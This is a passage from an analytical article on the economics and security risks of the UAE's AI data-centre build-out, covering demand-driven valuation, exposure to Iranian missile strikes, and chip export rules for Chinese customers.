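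Demand matters more than any of the war costs in the short-war case. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 5 per cent rise in revenue increases a data centre's value by about 8.5 per cent. If an equal fall reduces the value by a similar amount, a modest discount to attract nervous customers would wipe out the UAE's pre-war advantage.

### If the build-out falls short

The critics' economic and security arguments are in some tension. If the build-out failed because of its cost, fewer chips would be beyond Washington's control and Iran would have fewer valuable targets.

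A full build-out would put more at risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centres will consume more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, of which the Emirati project would account for less than 5 per cent. Losing it would be very expensive for its owners but would leave most American AI capacity intact. They argue, however, that a country able to take even a single-digit share of global computing offline could do real harm. Iran might be able to take that much offline with missiles.

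Other dangers do not depend on size. The November rule starts to require a licence for Chinese customers at 334 B200s, and the two finished buildings could hold more than 200 times that number. A thief needs access to only one copy of a model's weights to steal them. Commercial failure could make the China problem worse, because a company with thousands of idle chips has more reason to accept a customer it would otherwise turn away.
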